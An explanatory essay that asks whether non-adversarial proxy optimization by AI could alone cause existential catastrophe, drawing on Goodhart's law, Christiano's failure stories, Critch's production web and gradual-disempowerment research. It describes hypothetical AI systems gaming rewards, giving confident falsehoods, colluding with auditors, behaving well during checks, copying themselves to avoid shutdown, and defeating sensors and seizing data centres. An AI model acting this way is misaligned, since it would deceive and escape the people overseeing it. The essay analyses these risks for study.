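# Whether non-adversarial proxy optimization alone could cause existential catastrophe

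## What the question asks and the ideas it depends on

Proxy optimization means pursuing a measurable quantity in place of a goal that is harder to measure. For example, nutrition advice once treated fat as something to cut, and fat intake was a convenient measure of how healthy a diet was because it was easy to understand and the figures were easy to find. Closer study then showed that the kind of fat matters a great deal. Trans fats do harm, polyunsaturated fats seem to do good, and the evidence on saturated fats is unclear, as David Manheim, a public health researcher, recounts in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020). Someone who cut all fats alike could improve the number while giving up the fats that were probably helping.

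Nobody in that case schemed or lied. Some AI safety researchers ask whether ordinary failures like this, in a world that relies heavily on AI systems, could add up to an existential catastrophe, roughly the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. In this scenario, AI systems pursue approval, profit or reported safety very effectively, and people gradually lose control of where society is going, whereas in more familiar accounts of AI catastrophe a machine turns on its makers. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described one version of this gradual loss of control in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*.

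### Proxies, goals and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of the goal people care about. Schools track test scores because they care about education, and governments track GDP because they care about welfare. The true goal is what people would want on reflection, and the proxy only partly matches it.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes the idea of proxy optimization precise with a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). The model represents a state of the world as a list of n numbers, one for each feature that affects how good the state is. The true utility function depends on all n features, while the proxy utility function depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n. For example, if a university department measures its research by counting publications, the count leaves out features such as the papers'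 originality and significance. A proxy can also be defective because it gives the right features the wrong weights, or because it measures something nobody cares about that happens to correlate with something people do care about.

A "true goal" may not exist when millions of people want different things. Neth's model does not require anyone to be able to write down the true utility function, but it does assume that there is a correct way to trade one person's well-being against another's. Manheim points out that a committee whose members have incompatible values may have no coherent goal for a metric to track, and the same may be true of a whole society, which has many more members. This difficulty matters less for a question about catastrophe than for one about the best policy, because people who disagree about which future would be best can still agree that some futures would be terrible.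 For the question about catastrophe, the true goal only needs to be definite enough to rule those futures out.

Proxy failure occurs when pushing the proxy higher eventually lowers the true goal. In Neth's hypothetical example of the department, counting publications improves research at first. Then the researchers run short of time and start publishing many variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

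How far a process goes along that path depends on optimization pressure, meaning how strongly the process selects for high proxy scores. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cannot act on the goal G directly and acts on a metric M instead. The regulator sets a threshold c and permits only system states in which M is at least c. Raising c increases the pressure. A machine learning developer increases the pressure by having a system try more candidate answers before keeping the highest-scoring one, or by letting training move the system's behaviour further from its starting point.

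Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people try to use them for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase by Strathern. Manheim thinks the social scientist Donald Campbell found the effect before Goodhart.

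The popular wording of Goodhart's law claims less than people often take from it, because a measure can stop being informative without anything getting worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) draws this distinction between a weak and a strong Goodhart's law. Under the strong law, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options, so choosing a still higher score leads, on average, to a worse outcome. An argument for catastrophe requires an effect at least as bad as the strong law's.

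### Four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Height correlates with skill at basketball, but a coach who picks players on height alone will not get the best team, because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for whatever separates the measure from the goal. In the simplest model M = G + noise. Suppose that G and the noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The expected value of the goal at a score of m is then

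E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, a candidate who scores 10 has an expected true value of 5. Manheim and Garrabrant regard some such shortfall as unavoidable with any inexact metric. But the expected true value still rises with the score, so selection continues to help. *On Goodhart's law* finds the same for normally distributed errors. However, it finds that the strong law applies when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous successes.

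In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into conditions where nobody had observed the relationship between proxy and goal. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limits stops tracking wind damage in the most destructive storms. This can happen because a rule was fitted to too narrow a range of data, or because the world works differently past a certain boundary. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, treats the extremal variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change in behaviour is sharp. Someone who knows how noisy a measure is can use Bayes' rule to discount for the noise, but no such correction is available for conditions that no one has observed.

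Causal Goodhart occurs when the optimizer's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. For example, a teacher who wants better-educated pupils might change their grades, which raises the metric without teaching them anything. A subtler case is a planner who chooses windmill sites using an accurate model of wind speed, then finds that the windmills have slowed the wind.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals acts in ways that make the measure unreliable. The standard example is a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and some people responded by breeding cobras.

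Regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart count as non-adversarial. Each can arise when a single optimizer pursues a proxy in good faith, although Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together in practice. The adversarial variant is harder to classify. An AI system rewarded for a high score is in much the same position as the cobra breeders, since the developer supplies the incentive and the system finds an unforeseen way to earn the reward. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, this could count as adversarial even if the system has no hostile intent. Their adversarial category therefore covers much more than scheming, and the question about catastrophe needs a different boundary between adversarial and non-adversarial optimization.

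### Where non-adversarial optimization ends

Non-adversarial proxy optimization is the optimization of a proxy by systems that neither seek influence for themselves nor deceive people to protect a hidden aim. Influence-seeking, which many authors call power-seeking, means acting to gain or keep control over resources, people or institutions beyond what the assigned task calls for. For example, an AI system that a lobbying firm instructs to win votes for a bill will gain influence over legislators if it works well, but that influence is part of the task. If the system also copies itself to outside servers so that the firm cannot switch it off, it is seeking influence.

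Much of the odd behaviour that researchers have recorded in AI systems is non-adversarial. Specification gaming, for example, is scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not intend. A commenter on *What failure looks like* cites a well-known case in which a system playing a boat-racing game under a badly chosen reward collected power-ups instead of finishing the race. The commenter treats this as evidence against influence-seeking, because a system that wanted influence would have had reason to finish the race properly, so that its makers would trust it and leave it running. This inference works only for gaming that people can see, but it does show that a system can defeat its designers' purpose without having any aims regarding them.

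A non-adversarial system can still mislead people. Suppose a company trains an assistant on customers' ratings, and customers give higher ratings to confident answers than to accurate ones. The assistant will learn to give confident answers, some of them false, because they score well, and customers will believe the false ones. If the company changed the ratings so that false confidence scored badly, further training would remove the habit, and the assistant would not resist. The assistant becomes adversarial if it begins to behave well during checks so that the company will leave its habits alone, or if it tries to stop the company from changing the ratings, because it is then protecting an aim or holding on to influence.

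*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses a different standard, under which adversarial Goodhart begins when the trained system actively manipulates the proxy. The paper studies what happens when developers optimize a language model against a learned imitation of human judgement, but it leaves out adversarial Goodhart because its models were too weak for such strategies. Suppose a system's reward depends on a camera feed, and the system learns to interfere with the camera. It is then adversarial by the standard of *Scaling Laws*, but not by the standard of influence and hidden aims if it interferes only because doing so raised its score. If it goes on to obstruct the technician who comes to repair the camera, the second standard no longer gives an obvious answer, because the obstruction can be described either as one more action that scored well or as an attempt to keep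 control of the equipment.

Christiano acknowledges in his essay that "there isn't a clean line" between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that is no longer pursuing the proxy at all. Researchers dispute how much of the danger lies in that middle ground, and whether systems under strong enough pressure would stay on the harmless-looking side of it. The distinction is still useful because the clear cases on either side call for different evidence. Developers can find a flawed objective by looking at what it rewards, but to find a hidden aim they have to get past a system that is working to conceal it.

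### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A review of his 2020 book *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists the forms he allows: extinction, a collapse from which civilization cannot recover, and a permanent dystopia. In the book, Ord connects these forms through the idea of lock-in, a state that people can no longer reverse even if most of them want to. Extinction locks in a world without humans. A permanent dystopia, in his words, is "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form".

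An existential catastrophe therefore does not require extinction, which matters here because scenarios about proxies tend to end with people still alive. These scenarios usually involve delegation, the transfer of decisions from people to AI systems, whether in single tasks or in whole institutions. If delegation goes far enough, the result is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. In an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, Ord compared the position humans could end up in with that of chimpanzees, which are clever but live at the mercy of another species. If humanity permanently lost the ability to steer its future, and that future was much worse as a result, this would be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition even if nobody had died.

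That condition requires both that the loss of control be permanent and that the resulting future be bad. A loss of control that people could reverse after fifty miserable years would be a lesser disaster. A permanent loss of control over a future that turned out well would also be a lesser disaster, if it counts as one at all. Ord also sorts dystopias by who wants them, and one of his types is a dystopia that nobody wants, including the rulers. Proxy optimization would most naturally produce that type, since the people who set the targets would lose control along with everyone else.

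Ord's definition is vague about what "potential" means and how much of it must be lost. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses how to understand "potential" and surveys several competing definitions, starting with those that equate existential catastrophe with extinction. Counting only extinction would give a sharper question. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) uses the label "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" and notes that earlier work on Goodhart's law had not set out to identify which models would be informative for investigating the extinction-level version. But the narrower definition would exclude by stipulation the outcomes that proxy optimization would most plausibly cause. Ord's definition includes them, so the argument can be about whether they would happen and how bad they would be.

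### What "alone" demands

In this question, *alone* means that no influence-seeking system is involved in causing the catastrophe. Other causes may still contribute, such as human greed or carelessness, competition between firms, and governments that react too late. The question covers a company that tells its AI systems to maximize profit, and whose systems do exactly that, but not one whose systems start to accumulate power for their own ends.

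Many well-known accounts fail to meet this demanding condition. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from Ord's book published in Nautilus, describes an AI system that hides thousands of copies of itself, takes over unsecured computers, and acquires money and human helpers until people can no longer stop it. Its designers have given it a reward function that is a poor proxy for human values, and it deceives and overpowers people to protect its reward. The catastrophe therefore depends on influence-seeking, so the scenario does not support the claim about proxies alone.

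Ord briefly comes closer to this question in the same extract, where he writes that an attempt to give an AI system human values would yield only a flawed copy of them. He says the result might resemble the shallow contentment of *Brave New World* or the disempowerment of *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots built to keep people from harm leave them with nothing to do. He treats these as something like best cases because they assume the builders are at least trying to get human values right. He also expects sufficiently intelligent systems of the current type to go on to deceive and overpower people. If he is right, a purely non-adversarial catastrophe might be rare in practice because AI systems would usually seek influence first. It could still be possible, so the claim that it is possible and the claim that it is rare need separate arguments.

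Cases in which proxy optimization and an influence-seeking system both contribute cause the most confusion. Proxies might weaken human control for decades until an influence-seeking system takes the control that remains, meeting little resistance. Proxy optimization would be an important cause of such a catastrophe, and addressing it could help prevent one, but it would not have been enough by itself. We can test a mixed case by imagining it without the influence-seeking system and asking whether humanity would still have ended up in a future that was both much worse and beyond repair.

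"Could" here also means more than logical possibility, since almost any disaster is logically possible. Nobody can measure the probability by repeating the experiment and counting catastrophes. Ord told Fitch that risks of this kind require "evidential probabilities", which rest on the best available evidence together with some inductive reasoning and forward thinking, and he admitted that scientists are less comfortable with them. An estimate made this way depends heavily on how one divides the scenario into claims that evidence can support or undermine.

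## Writing the story out as premises

Paul Christiano has told this kind of story twice, in *What failure looks like* (March 2019) and *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). The second gives more detail about how people would try to prevent the failure and why they might not succeed. Both are narratives, and a narrative can be persuasive without making clear which of its claims the ending depends on. Stating those claims separately makes them easier to check against evidence.

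Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a world in which people have not solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. He wrote in the comments that in his median outcome, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The question about proxies alone concerns Part I of the essay, because Part II introduces systems that seek influence.

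### Part I of the 2019 essay

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search for the action most likely to win his vote. Christiano points out that these methods suit any goal that is easy to measure over a short time. Now suppose the campaigner wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, which depends on whether her election would help create the kind of society he wants. The campaigner cannot learn to do this by trying things and counting votes, and so has to understand what she is doing and why it should help.

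Christiano lists five pairs of goals that differ in this way:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to their knowledge of the world |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping people live good lives |
| Lowering reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

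Trial and error favours the left-hand column because it needs a score for each attempt. A police department gets a new figure for reported crime every week, but it has no record of crimes that never happened and can't be sure which patrols prevented them. People already find measurable goals easier to pursue for this reason. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the difference, because it lets people try far more strategies and search through far more possible actions. This would matter even if human deliberation about the future got no worse, as long as other forms of reasoning improved faster.

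People will try to use this power by constructing proxies for what they care about, and Christiano gives four examples of how these proxies would fail. Corporations deliver value to consumers, as measured by profit, but eventually make most of their profit by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors in these companies sometimes try to use their proceeds to change the world, but their advisers eventually learn to convince them that they have had an effect when they have not. Police forces reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security, but later do so by hiding their own failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens. Legislation seems to address real problems, but eventually it seems that way because voters can no longer perceive those problems. In each case, the later behaviour also damages people's means of discovering the failure.

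For a while people keep up, improving the proxy and restricting the worst abuses as they recognize problems. If companies profit from misleading advertisements, for example, a regulator can ban the practices it finds. As the economy becomes more complex, human officials can no longer work out which practices mislead, so the regulator starts to use AI systems too. It then has to judge how well those systems work, and might do so by another proxy, such as how few consumers later report being misled. The advertisers' systems and the regulator's systems can both score well if consumers never find out they were misled. At the end of this process, Christiano writes, attempts at large-scale repair meet opposition from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals".

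There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Populist movements push for reform without knowing what to reform. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Informed people disagree in good faith about whether the situation is bad, because people do get richer for a while and the loss of control looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", though he added in the comments that the whole period might seem brief to an onlooker, since he expects AI to accelerate change so much around that time.

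### The 2021 story

A natural response to Part I is that people would improve their measurements. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* they do, and this works for a long time.

Outer alignment fails when the training objective differs from what people want, and inner alignment fails when the trained system pursues something other than that objective. Christiano mostly sets inner failures aside. The machines in his story try to produce what their training rewarded, which is results that look good to people.

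The story opens with an economic boom. Machine learning systems run factories and warehouses, choose investments and help armies decide which drones to buy. They soon produce designs and investment arguments that nobody can evaluate, so people judge by results, checking that companies pay their shareholders, consumers like the products and cities stay safe in war games.

People can fix the early failures. An automated financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent results without any matching revenue. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as corrupted communications make everything there look fine. People respond by extending the measurements. They penalize an adviser if a fraud comes to light later, replace the original accounts with corrected ones, and check on the city by satellite. The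 systems learn that a good early result counts for little if something looks wrong a year later. People then audit the auditors and install so many cameras that tampering with one would show up on a hundred others.

When drones can steal, kidnap and extort without being traced, governments introduce surveillance and bookkeeping that make someone answerable for each attack. Cities stay safe, although no human really understands how the rules work. People are healthier, better educated and happier by every measure they have.

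Meanwhile the automated economy becomes too complicated for people to inspect. Investigators take a factory apart and cannot tell what the components are for. Some AI auditors report no problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a danger but cannot demonstrate it in terms a human would understand. At one stage people could still have shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would have made itself militarily irrelevant.

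Eventually the machines defeat all the sensors at once. They corrupt or destroy the equipment, seize data centres, replace the training data with images of perfect news, and stop or kill the people who try to intervene. According to Christiano, better sensors could not have prevented this indefinitely, because a machine that designs a sensor must itself optimize something people can already measure. Real progress required people to anticipate new ways they might be fooled, which they did too slowly.

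Christiano does not present this story as his forecast. He writes that, compared with what he expects, alignment is harder in the story, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these axes, which describes how its assumptions compare with his expectations, not how likely the story is. The world in the story also goes from somewhat strange to runaway technological growth in about three years, which he thinks is a bit fast. He would find the story significantly less frightening if progress were much slower, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

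Another of his caveats matters more for the question about proxies alone. In the discussion that followed, Christiano said that one of the least realistic parts of the story was its assumption that the machines' aims are all natural generalizations of their training objectives. A trained system might instead come to care about its training score for its own sake, or about some unrelated goal that it conceals until it has power. The assumption excludes concealed goals from the story, so someone who rejects it has less reason to think that proxy optimization would stay non-adversarial. Even under this assumption, the ending is hard to call non-adversarial, because machines that seize data centres and kill people are taking control well beyond their tasks. The earlier stages fit the definition better.

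### Six premises

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, condenses Part I into five steps and identifies two things that it leaves unclear. Christiano does not fully explain why people could never regain control, and he does not settle how bad the resulting world would be. Clarke's own final step combines the failure to take back influence with its permanent loss, but a society could fail to act in time and still recover later. Separating these claims gives six premises:

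1. The gap premise: pushing important proxies far enough does serious harm to the goals behind them.
2. The pressure premise: AI systems optimize those proxies strongly enough to reach the harmful range.
3. The delegation premise: people hand over enough control for the harm to affect the course of society as a whole.
4. The non-correction premise: people do not fix the problem in time.
5. The permanence premise: nobody can undo the result later.
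6. The severity premise: the result is bad enough to count as existential.

The requirement that no system seeks influence or protects a hidden aim restricts how each of the six premises may come true, rather than adding a seventh. If people fail to correct the drift only because AI systems sabotage the regulators to stay in power, the non-correction premise is true, but the catastrophe does not come from proxy optimization alone.

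Christiano relies on the gap premise in *What failure looks like* when he writes that "over time those proxies will come apart". His four institutions illustrate the claim but don't prove it. Since people keep improving their proxies in both stories, the premise has to hold for improved proxies as well as crude ones. It would be false if the harm levelled off at a tolerable point however hard people optimized the proxies, or if developers learned to train systems directly on the hard-to-measure goals.

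The pressure premise is separate because a proxy can have a harmful range that nobody ever reaches. It rests on Christiano's expectation that machine learning will let people "try a huge number of possible strategies". The premise would be false if firms and governments stopped well short of that range, perhaps because further gains in the score cost too much or nobody in charge cared enough to pursue them.

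The delegation premise appears in Christiano's prediction that "powerful optimization with easily-measurable goals" will determine society's trajectory. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes chief executives whose main remaining job is deciding how to delegate to machines, and who can discuss their own companies only with talking points from AI assistants. Clarke reads Part I as assuming that AI is responsible for a very large fraction of the economy, though Christiano's essay doesn't state this. The premise would be false, even in an economy full of AI systems, if people still made the most consequential decisions and had independent grounds for them.

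Christiano gives two reasons to believe the non-correction premise. In the 2019 essay, people who know that something is wrong cannot act on it because "large-scale attempts to fix the problem are themselves opposed". The 2021 story describes people who do not know what to act on, since "eventually we can’t tell real scary stories from bogus scary stories". Either obstacle would be enough, so a critic has to show that people would both notice the harm and be able to act in time. That could happen if the harm appeared in places the systems did not control, and if rival states agreed to slow down.

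The permanence premise requires more than a failure to act in time, since a society that failed to act might still recover when the systems broke down or a later generation rebuilt its institutions. Christiano rules out recovery when he writes that "we ultimately lose any real ability to influence our society’s trajectory", but Part I contains little argument for this claim, and Clarke proposes five mechanisms to support it. The premise would be false if people kept a realistic way to regain that influence, even a slow and difficult one.

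Part I gives the severity premise less support than it gives the other five. It ends with a future in which present human values are "just one of many forces in the world", and such a future could still contain a great many good lives. The 2021 story ends with people "either dead or totally disempowered", which is plainly severe, but the seizures that lead to this outcome are hard to call non-adversarial. The premise would be false if people kept enough freedom and resources for a good future, even one much smaller than they might have had.

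### The police example

Imagine a city that judges its police force by the number of complaints residents file and the share of residents who report feeling safe. The city asks an AI system to improve both.

At first the numbers improve because policing improves. The gap premise concerns what happens once the easy improvements run out. A longer complaint form would reduce the number of complaints, and so would quiet pressure on the people who file them. Clarke suggests that even a system with a short planning horizon might offer better protection to residents who do not complain. CompStat, which US police departments use to track crime and police activity, is a human precedent. Its figures affect officers' promotion and pay. Clarke, whose source is a podcast, reports widespread under-recording of crime. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers said in interviews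 that the real fall was about 40%. Crime fell by either figure, so these figures show that the measure exaggerated the improvement but do not by themselves show that it caused harm. Clarke's case for harm rests on the victims of unrecorded crimes and on people whom officers unjustly targeted to raise their activity figures. Clarke considers it plausible that the pressure on these numbers left cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat.

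A human commander who wanted fewer complaints might think of a dozen tricks. An AI system could test thousands of versions of the complaint form and keep the one that led to the fewest complaints, without anyone intending to discourage residents from complaining. This is the pressure premise applied to a city. The premise would be false here if the city told the system to stop once complaints reached an acceptable level, or if the harmful versions of the form were too rare for the search to find.

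How much damage the system can do depends on what it controls. If it only draws up patrol schedules, it has little opportunity to suppress complaints. The delegation premise requires a system closer to one that runs the complaints office, keeps the crime records and writes the force's messages to the public. It also requires commanders to approve the system's proposals because they have no independent way to judge them. A separate complaints body with its own staff and records would prevent much of the damage.

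Councillors would normally learn about a failing force from complaints and surveys, which the system now shapes. They could still look at hospital admissions and insurance claims, or listen to journalists. Clarke thinks people eventually caught the manipulation of CompStat because outsiders can at least partly understand human institutions, and expects interference by machine learning systems to be harder to catch. The non-correction premise requires the other sources of evidence to fail too. For example, the city might use an AI inspector and judge it by how often official records later confirm its findings, even though the police system writes those records.

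Up to this point the city can recover. Voters can replace the mayor, and the new mayor can switch the system off and copy the methods of a better-run city. The permanence premise would be true only if similar systems were in use almost everywhere, leaving no better-run city to copy, and courts, newspapers and elections had deteriorated in the same way. It would be more likely to hold if few people still knew how to police a city without the system.

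Even then, the severity premise would need its own argument. People whose police hid crimes and discouraged complaints might still be richer and more comfortable than people are today. But policing has wider consequences than most services, because a force that coerces citizens can stop them from organizing to change anything else. If police forces did this everywhere and permanently, humanity would lose the power to choose its future, whereas merely leaving burglaries unrecorded would make people worse off but still able to decide most of what happened to them.

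## Versions in which firms, markets and states pursue the proxies

In the police example, the city's trouble came from one system with a badly chosen target. In other accounts of catastrophe, no single system is at fault. Firms compete, governments respond to firms, and people as a whole lose control even though every AI system may be doing roughly what its owner asked. These accounts seem like natural candidates for a catastrophe without influence-seeking machines, though some of them depend on more than proxies.

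### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the first, technology companies sell "management assistants", software that reads a firm's cash flows and internal communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly. Firms that keep human managers fall behind and come under pressure to automate too.

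In Critch's scenario, the most automated firms deal fastest with one another. Companies in materials, construction and utilities trade with robotic manufacturers until they form a network, which Critch calls the production web, that can operate without any outside input. Within a few years, most of its human workers have left with generous retirement packages. Banks are too slow for the web's deals, so its firms switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail they relied on.

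At first people benefit, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The low prices also make the firms hard to challenge in court, because courts applying competition law consider whether consumers benefit. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, the web's facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The web keeps growing and uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which its machines don't need. People die out as a result, although nobody in the story intended to kill them.

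Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports from the firms, but countries with looser rules attract the web's business and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Critch calls what the versions share a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different moments, and anyone who wanders off soon catches up. Keeping one friend away from the restaurant might be harder than persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else.

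In the production web, firms compete to produce, and those that keep slow human steps lose business to those that remove them. Automation therefore continues even if some managers resist it. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down individual AI systems would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

In this story, firms pursue production and courts treat cheap goods as a sign that nobody is being harmed, and both measures keep looking good while the water runs out. But Critch adds that "maximizing production" describes the firms' objectives only loosely. Their true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, which training shaped around whatever made businesses productive in the early years, and such a firm might be pursuing something else by now. Proxy optimization explains the firm's behavior if it sells cheap goods because sales are profitable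 and turns to machine customers once they pay better. But if it sells cheap goods to keep people from interfering until its factories are safe, it is protecting a hidden aim, and the story no longer supports the claim that proxy optimization alone could cause a catastrophe. The word "appeasing" suggests the second reading. Critch's fastest version is more clearly adversarial, since armed drones visit some heads of state to encourage them to accept a disarmament deal.

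The innocent reading has its own difficulty, because the firms' owners need air and water too, and a firm whose systems faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade just as fast. One possible explanation is that air and water are shared. A firm that stops polluting pays the whole cost and leaves the air almost as bad as before, so each firm's owners may prefer to continue even though they would all prefer that every firm stop. Governments have solved some problems like this with laws that bind everyone, but Critch's story works only if they fail here. In the version with automated banks, they might fail because countries compete for the web's business and because a late shutdown would mean civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive.

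### Institutions that no longer need people

Critch assumes in his story that markets and governments serve people reasonably well to begin with. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues ask why they do. A version of the paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence institutions in two ways. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so those who run them have practical reasons to keep people fed, educated and fairly content. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no one has seen a society without it.

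Kulveit and colleagues cite two figures to show the economy's dependence on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. People earn money by producing things for other people, then spend it on what they want. Earlier machines, such as the calculator, took over narrow tasks and left people to do the thinking around them. If AI systems can do the thinking as well, wages disappear, and so does most people's say in what the economy produces. Firms have strong reasons to replace workers with AI, since they can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing and owe it no minimum wage. Workers who expect AI to replace a skill also have less reason to learn it, which makes replacing them even more attractive. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so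 good pay in the early years would be weak evidence that workers are safe.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich through investments or state payments, but they make a shrinking share of economic decisions, and most activity ends up serving AI operations, such as ever larger computing facilities. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. People struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, though entertainment might still be almost free.

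Kulveit and colleagues treat cultural beliefs and practices as variants that compete to spread, much as organisms do. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, and others by exploiting human weaknesses. Until now, every idea has needed human hosts, and communities ruined by their ideas tended to lose out to rivals, which limited how harmful a lasting idea could be. If AI systems create, choose and pass on most cultural material, a belief could keep spreading even if it harms the people exposed to it. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and other companies' models later behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce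 it.

States have needed their citizens' taxes, labour and military service, and Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in treating this need as a reason governments became more responsive. A state that needs a skilled workforce has to build schools. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and they can refuse orders or stand aside during a coup. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to the public, as a partial preview of what happens when this need weakens. A government that drew its revenue from AI firms and used AI systems for policing and defence would need its citizens even less. It could also foresee and prevent the protests that people have historically used to force concessions.

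Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state, firms and public opinion can influence each other in harmful ways as easily as they can keep each other in check. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. They also argue that solving a problem in one part of society can create a vulnerability in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could eat, but the government would have leverage over them and no longer depend on their taxes. They would have to rely on it to keep treating them well. Similarly, if the state protects people from manipulative AI content, the same powers let it decide what citizens see.

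None of these steps requires AI systems to plan together or seek power. An AI company lobbies against a regulation because it would cut profits, a government automates its army because a rival has, and someone with an AI partner argues that such relationships deserve more respect. Each responds to an immediate incentive. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the drift can happen "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

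### How far this is a proxy story

Part of the argument is directly about proxy optimization. Existing institutions already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems could pursue those rewards more effectively. For example, a media company that earns money from attention could use AI to find the content people have the most trouble putting down. This part of the argument repeats Christiano's story and depends on the gap and pressure premises.

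The rest of the argument concerns bargaining power, and it can hold even if no one pushes a measure to an extreme. For example, a finance ministry might pay for schools because educated workers pay more tax, then cut the schools' budget once AI firms supply nearly all of its revenue. The ministry would be pursuing revenue no harder than before, but people would have less to offer it.

Profit and tax revenue have tracked human welfare fairly well in economies where firms and governments needed human workers, and AI could end that need. This resembles extremal Goodhart, except that the conditions change because technology replaces people, not because the proxy is optimized harder. We therefore learn little about this part of the argument from experiments that optimize a fixed proxy harder, and more from the history of states that did not need their citizens' taxes. But even those rentier states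 still employ human soldiers and officials, so Kulveit and colleagues are extrapolating from states that were partly independent of their people to nearly full independence, which has never occurred.

Lost bargaining power matters most for the non-correction and permanence premises. Workers who can strike and soldiers who can refuse orders have a way to undo the harm that bad proxies cause, and people without such leverage may be stuck with it. This helps support the claim that people could never regain control, for which Christiano's 2019 essay offered little argument. But if nearly all the harm came from lost leverage and hardly any from flawed measures, proxies would not have caused the catastrophe, even if no scheming machines were involved.

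Some of the harsher outcomes are also hard to call "non-adversarial". Kulveit and colleagues imagine states that optimize for "their own persistence and power" and manage people as potential threats. This counts as proxy optimization alone if human officials run the state, but not if AI systems make the decisions and act to preserve the state's power beyond anything people asked for.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

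The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already described slow routes to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025). Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, in which an abrupt event caused by very capable AI kills or permanently cripples humanity, from accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken economic and political structures until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

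Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a "perfect storm" scenario, which Jedlička (2026) summarizes in *Why do we need social singularity?* as a combination of manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite the accumulative hypothesis as related work, but in their scenario society may keep running smoothly with people no longer in charge, whereas in Kasirzadeh's it breaks down. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies both as gradual loss of control, a risk it treats as unintentional and caused by many agents.

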